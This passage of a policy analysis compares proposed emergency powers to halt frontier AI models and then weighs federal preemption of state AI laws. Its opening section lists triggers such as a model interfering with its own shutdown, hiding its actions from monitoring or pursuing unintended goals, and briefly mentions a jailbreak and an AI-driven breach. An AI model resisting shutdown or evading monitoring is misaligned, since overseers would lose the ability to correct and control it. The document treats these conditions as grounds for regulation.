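The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the homeland security secretary decide whether to stop a model, but only after determining that a listed incident has occurred. The list includes a model interfering with its own shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. It also includes unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of economic damage. The bill sets no standard of proof for the secretary's determination.

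A developer would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The developer could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Disobeying the order could cost the developer up to $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum for a single violation.

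The bill's damage thresholds are much lower than the FRONTIER Act's, but the secretary could not act on a warning alone. A user's jailbreak like the one Amazon found is not on the list. The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach either, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to technology that a company makes available to others. OpenAI had never planned to release the research model that drove most of the attack. The sponsors cited the breach when they introduced the bill, but its text dates from 13 July, before the breach became public.

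### Britain's missing power

The Commons select committee wants a British regulator to be able to restrict or halt unsafe development as well as deployment. That power would cover models that a company uses only internally. A bill would have to set the standard of proof, the timetable and the appeals process.

Governments could borrow from British workplace law, under which a health and safety inspector who believes an activity risks serious injury can stop it immediately. The employer can appeal to a tribunal, but the ban normally stays in force until the tribunal rules. In 2018 the Supreme Court decided that the tribunal can consider evidence that emerged after the inspector acted. In that case, an inspector had closed off corroded metal stairways on a Chevron oil platform, and later tests showed that they were strong enough. A similar rule for AI would let officials act on how a danger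 looks at the time, and let the developer clear its model with better tests.

The British government has rejected a "kill switch" to shut down a model in an emergency. The lawyers who report this decision on Mondaq argue that a switch would work only with international agreement on when and how to use it, though ministers may have had other reasons for rejecting it. Jonathan Reynolds has since said that Britain could lose access to the best models if it slows frontier AI by law. That concern would also apply to a kill switch.

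A British order could not stop a model running on American servers, but it could cut off users in Britain. That might be enough if the danger came from a model connected to British hospitals or banks. British users can also lose access even if Britain has no power to stop a model, as Fable's did in June under the American order.

| Procedure | Who decides | What they must show | Speed | Internal use | Appeal |
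|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order | Commerce secretary | Risk of foreign military-intelligence use | Hours | Foreign staff only | Limited challenge in court |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk; "adequate evidence" at a hearing | Immediate | Covered | Department hearing; court after a final order |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable and imminent catastrophe | When the judge rules | Covered | A judge considers the case before any halt |
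| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | That a listed incident has occurred | Immediate | Apparently not covered if the technology is never offered to others | Reconsideration within five days; appeals court |
| UK committee's proposal | New regulator | For a bill to settle | For a bill to settle | Covered | For a bill to settle |

### Halting a safe model or missing a dangerous one

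Officials with these powers can mistakenly halt a safe model or leave a dangerous one running. A higher standard of proof makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common.

Suppose officials receive warnings about 100 models, five of which are dangerous. If they act on weak evidence, they halt all five but also 40 safe models. If they require strong evidence, they halt only two of the dangerous models and one safe one. Each wrongful halt costs $20 million a day until a review ends it, and each dangerous model they miss does $10 billion of damage.

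| Evidence needed | Safe models halted | Dangerous models missed | Total cost with a 45-day review | Total cost with a 5-day review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40 | 0 | $36 billion | $4 billion |
| Strong | 1 | 3 | $30.9 billion | $30.1 billion |

Requiring strong evidence is slightly cheaper with the slow review, but acting on weak evidence is much cheaper with the fast one, because officials correct their mistakes before the costs build up. These figures are invented, and they assume the review always reaches the right answer. If each missed model did $100 billion of damage, acting on weak evidence would be cheaper even with a 45-day review.

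A legislature can also choose whether the review comes before or after the halt. If the review comes first, customers can keep using the model in the meantime, but so can attackers. Halting the model later would not remove what an attacker had already learned about a bank's software. Loveless makes this argument for the June order in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, calling it the conservative choice to stop access first and judge the technical merits later.

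But even a short halt is a powerful threat. Anthropic had already filed to sell shares to the public when Lutnick's letter arrived, and a president could threaten a developer with a five-day halt just before such a sale. The FRONTIER Act would prevent the secretary from issuing repeated provisional orders on the same facts. A legislature could go further and let the secretary act immediately on fairly weak evidence, but have the order expire after a week unless a judge with independent technical advice confirmed it. That would have given Anthropic a ruling by 19 June.

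Narrower orders would also do less harm when they are mistaken. Lutnick's order did not restrict American users, who lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to suspend a single account or pattern of use. Officials would also have to consider ordering milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one ability or moving users to an earlier version.

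### Models that nobody can recall

None of these powers can recall a model that people have already downloaded. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, his bill as currently written would not affect such models because a developer can't fix copies that other people hold. The FRONTIER Act would extend an emergency order to modified versions of a model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them, so an unconnected person who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

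A developer can't withdraw a downloadable model after publishing it, so officials need to act before then, when they have the least evidence of harm. This is the strongest argument for a low standard of proof, since the developer can still publish the model if the delay turns out to be a mistake.

Downloadable models also reduce the value of halting other models. Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that reproduced the exploit in Amazon's report, and its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, publishes models for anyone to download. Before halting a model, officials should check whether attackers could get the same help from a downloadable one, which can't be recalled.

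## Deciding whether national law should override state laws

The FRONTIER Act would give federal officials new powers over frontier models and stop states from making some rules of their own. When a national law overrides state laws on the same subject, it is called preemption. According to Saxena, the preemption clause drew more opposition than anything else in the June draft from which the bill developed.

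### A minimum, a maximum or a ban

A national minimum, or "floor", lets states go further than Congress did, as about 30 states do by setting a minimum wage above the federal one. A national maximum, or "ceiling", stops them from going further. For example, federal law has barred states from making their own rules on airline fares and routes since 1978. The EU's AI Act is also largely a maximum, because member states can restrict AI further only where the Act allows it. A moratorium bans state rules without replacing them with a national rule.

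Suppose Congress required developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. If this were a minimum standard, a state could keep a 24-hour deadline, but the federal deadline would replace a 15-day one. If it were a maximum, the deadline would be 72 hours everywhere. If Congress instead imposed a moratorium, it would set no deadline and states could not enforce theirs, so developers would not have to report incidents.

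A moratorium is also the hardest form of preemption to defend in court. The Supreme Court has held that Congress can't bar states from legislating in a field unless it also regulates private conduct there (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*).

### The price of a federal bill

The AI industry's allies in Congress have wanted preemption of state laws in return for accepting federal rules. Jay Obernolte, who had supported a moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill that overrode state laws, according to Bullock. Lori Trahan eventually agreed, and Obernolte accepted audits and incident reporting. Fu and Phillips-Robins find a similar bargain behind many older laws. Congress tends to act when an industry fears a growing number of state rules more than it fears one federal rule, so each new state law makes a federal one more attractive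 to companies.

The November elections reduced the concessions needed to pass a safety law, but such a law will still need some Republican support. Democrats will have at least 56 senators, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. If President Trump vetoed a bill, both chambers would need two-thirds majorities to override him.

### From the moratorium to the three-year clause

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Its main sponsor, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband. Cruz voted to remove it after a compromise on a five-year moratorium collapsed, so the vote does not show that 99 senators oppose every kind of preemption. Republican leaders then tried to put preemption in the annual defence bill, but gave up in early December, according to Broadband Breakfast's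 *Scalise* (2025).

On 11 December 2025, Trump acted without Congress by issuing an executive order on state AI laws. He told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge the laws in court, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" ones, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had onerous laws. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reported that Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, replied that "an executive order can't block states".

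DeSantis was right that the order could not override a state law by itself. The task force has to persuade a judge, for example by arguing that a state law unconstitutionally burdens trade between states. In 2023 the Supreme Court made that argument harder to win by upholding California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though farmers in other states raised most of the pigs.

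The order has had little visible effect in court. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's law on AI discrimination, but Colorado replaced it in May before any judge ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That account conflicts with Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026), which in June reported no sign that the administration had gone to court against a state. Political pressure may have worked better. In February the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate Republicans that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier safety bill from Doug Fiefia, another Republican. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but failed in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

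On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* describes it as a four-page document that imposes no duties and overrides no state law. The framework did signal particular resistance to state laws on how companies develop models, and the June draft of the Great American AI Act would ban such laws for three years.

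### What the clause would displace

The June draft would override any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development covers what a developer does before release, including training a model, fine-tuning it and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. According to the sponsors' summary, states would keep laws that apply to everyone, such as fraud laws, and laws on how people use AI.

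The clause would override the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office says it would also override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another California law on watermarking AI content. Bullock thinks it would almost certainly override other state laws too, such as a Texas ban on developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material.

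State laws on children's chatbots are harder to classify. Idaho's law regulates the companies that operate chatbots, but an operator may be able to comply only by changing how it trains the model. Bullock expects judges to look at what a law does, regardless of its wording. In 2012 the Supreme Court blocked a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk, because a federal statute kept states from regulating slaughterhouses and the sales ban in effect did so. No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody can be sure how judges would read it. The clause could therefore lead to years of lawsuits, although it is meant to spare companies legal uncertainty.

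The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, has a narrower clause, which covers only disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

| State law | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois | Overridden for three years | Disclosure, audit and reporting duties overridden, with no end date |
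| California's law on training-data summaries | Overridden for three years | Probably stays, since it does not concern catastrophic risk |
| Rules to protect children from chatbots | Uncertain if they require changes to training | Stay |
| Rules on how employers use AI | Mostly stay | Stay, unless they impose duties on how developers build models |
| General laws on fraud and negligence | Stay | Stay |

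The July clause is also open to dispute. It bars "new substantive obligations", and a state could argue that duties already in force are not new, although the sponsors' summary of the bill names the three frontier laws as its target. The clause does not mention whistleblowers, so California's protection for employees would apparently survive. A state could apparently also ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models, as New York's legislature first tried to do, because such a ban is not a rule about disclosure, audits or reporting.

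On 19 November Trahan outlined a version that would turn the clause into a national minimum. She has not published the full text.

### The case for one national rule

A developer usually trains one model and offers it everywhere. If California required a change in training, people in Ohio would get the changed model too, although they have no vote in California. Fu and Phillips-Robins think the case for national rules is strongest for requirements like this, because developers sell similar products across the country and separate versions would be expensive. Federal agencies also know more about weapons and national security than any state does. Bullock doubts that Illinois can run a complicated audit programme for companies based elsewhere, however well it drafted its law.

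Industry groups emphasise the cost of state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents large technology companies, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA's economist expects from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions and covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is almost no help in working out the cost of obeying the three frontier laws. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, but states enacted only 131.

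The three states' frontier laws differ, but obeying one rarely means breaking another. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that they use largely the same definitions and require similar safety frameworks and transparency reports. Their deadlines for reporting incidents differ, but a developer that always meets the shortest applicable deadline will comply with all three laws. It still has to send three reports and make some extra filings in New York and Illinois, but that is a small burden for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

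Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, gives a better example from online safety, where some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Frontier developers could face a similar conflict if one state made them publish test results that another told them to keep secret. They could also have to duplicate work if Illinois and New York each required a different kind of audit. A federal law could deal with these problems when they arise, or forbid only state rules that make it impossible to comply with another state's.

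### The case for state laws

California, New York and Illinois all enacted frontier AI safety laws before either chamber of Congress had voted on one. The Los Angeles Times reported that state legislators, including Republicans, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, despite Trump's order.

Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", and the June draft in Congress copied some of California's transparency provisions almost word for word. But the three state laws are too similar to be much of an experiment, and nobody has results from them yet. Their similarity weakens this argument as well as the complaint about a patchwork of rules. Illinois's audits are the main exception, but a federal maximum passed in 2027 would end that experiment before the first audit.

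The strongest reason to leave states some power is that Congress might not update its law. It has not raised the federal minimum wage since 2009, and workers in many states earn more only because their legislatures could set higher minimums. If states could not exceed the federal standard for AI safety, a standard written for the models of 2026 could stay in force long after it became inadequate.

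### When Congress has overridden the states

Congress took control of air traffic in 1958, after fatal crashes between military and civilian aircraft that were flying under separate rules. Having to use different forms to report an AI incident in different states doesn't create that kind of danger.

Cars offer a closer comparison. California set the first American limits on exhaust emissions in the early 1960s, and manufacturers asked for a national standard once New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own limits. In 1967 Congress overrode the states but let California seek permission to keep stricter rules. Manufacturers were able to work with two standards, although each could affect how they built a car.

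Food labelling shows how the two sides can compromise. In the late 1980s, many states were considering different labels. Manufacturers wanted one national rule, but state leaders feared a national rule would be weak. Congress wrote tough rules and let states enforce them but not change them. The FRONTIER Act would similarly let state attorneys general sue developers under the federal law.

Congress replaced Vermont's 2014 law on labelling genetically modified food with a much weaker federal standard, which President Obama signed less than a month after the Vermont law took effect in 2016. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that most experts saw no added risk in such food, and that about half the states were considering similar laws. The case shows that Congress can move quickly against a state rule that industry finds intolerable, so it has less need to ban such rules in advance.

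Congress has also left differing state laws alone. In 2002 California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people when their personal data is stolen. By 2018 every state had one, with varying deadlines and definitions, and Congress still has not replaced them with a national law. Companies complain about the differences but do business in all 50 states.

The frontier laws currently resemble data-breach laws more than car standards, because they mostly require documents and reports. That would change if states began telling developers how to train their models. Supporters of preemption want Congress to act before then. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, argued in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets". Fu and Phillips-Robins partly agree. They think Congress does best when it acts after conflicting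 laws start to multiply but before states become attached to them. By that test, Congress could reasonably set national rules now but has little reason to forbid stronger state ones.

### Good rules with a harmful clause

Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but concluded that it would do more harm than good. He is more concerned about losing the laws states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029 than about the three existing ones. He expects the risks to become harder to deny as models improve, which should make stronger state laws possible. Since states pass such laws much more easily than Congress does, blocking state laws could leave the country with rules that were good for 2026 but soon inadequate.

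How much the three-year ban would matter depends largely on whether Congress would renew it and how useful the lost state laws would have been. Bullock's view that serious regulation of frontier AI will have to be federal casts some doubt on their usefulness. If he is right, the main value of future state laws might be to push Congress to act. That would still be useful, since state laws helped bring the industry's allies into negotiations.

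Other safety advocates were harsher about the June draft. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called its preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum one, according to Roll Call (2026). The narrower July clause changed some minds. Bullock described the FRONTIER Act as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", and Nathan Calvin of Encode called it "meaningfully better". Both comments come from *What They're Saying*, for which Lori Trahan's office selected favourable comments.

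### What each side might accept

The White House wants what Trump calls "one Federal Standard". It has said Congress should let states keep their laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and the government's own use of AI, according to Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026). It has not said it would accept a federal minimum for frontier safety that states could exceed, and Obernolte has not agreed to Trahan's version.

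OpenAI wants federal duties to replace state ones, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei now mostly favours a federal minimum that states could add to. Hendrix (2026) noted in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the June draft. Schruers said that preemption was not an end in itself and that companies needed a "harmonized national approach". A federal minimum would not guarantee such an approach, but a strong one would give states less reason to add their own duties.

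State officials in both parties object. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year clause. But Republican state leaders are split, and some have cited Trump's order as a reason to block AI bills. Fiefia, who signed the letter, would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines if states kept control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. He also objected to a three-year ban because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Keith reports this as a criticism of the FRONTIER Act, but the three-year limit comes from the June draft, and the July clause has no end date.

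Many safety groups could probably accept Congress overriding state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting only where it replaces them with strong federal rules. Bullock called that "a very reasonable compromise". Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts settle any direct conflicts with state law.

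Trahan's minimum would satisfy more of these groups, but someone would have to decide which state laws are "more protective". A state might require reports within 24 hours but only when somebody is hurt, while the federal law might allow 72 hours but also cover near misses. Neither would be clearly more protective. Congress could avoid many lawsuits by requiring each duty to be compared separately and letting an official rule quickly, subject to appeal in court.

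The July bill's clause also has no delayed start, so states could lose their powers as soon as the president signed it, months before the federal standards for safety frameworks were due and more than a year before the licensed assessments began. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, wants state laws to stand until their federal replacements are ready. Congress could do this by ending each state duty only when its federal equivalent takes effect.
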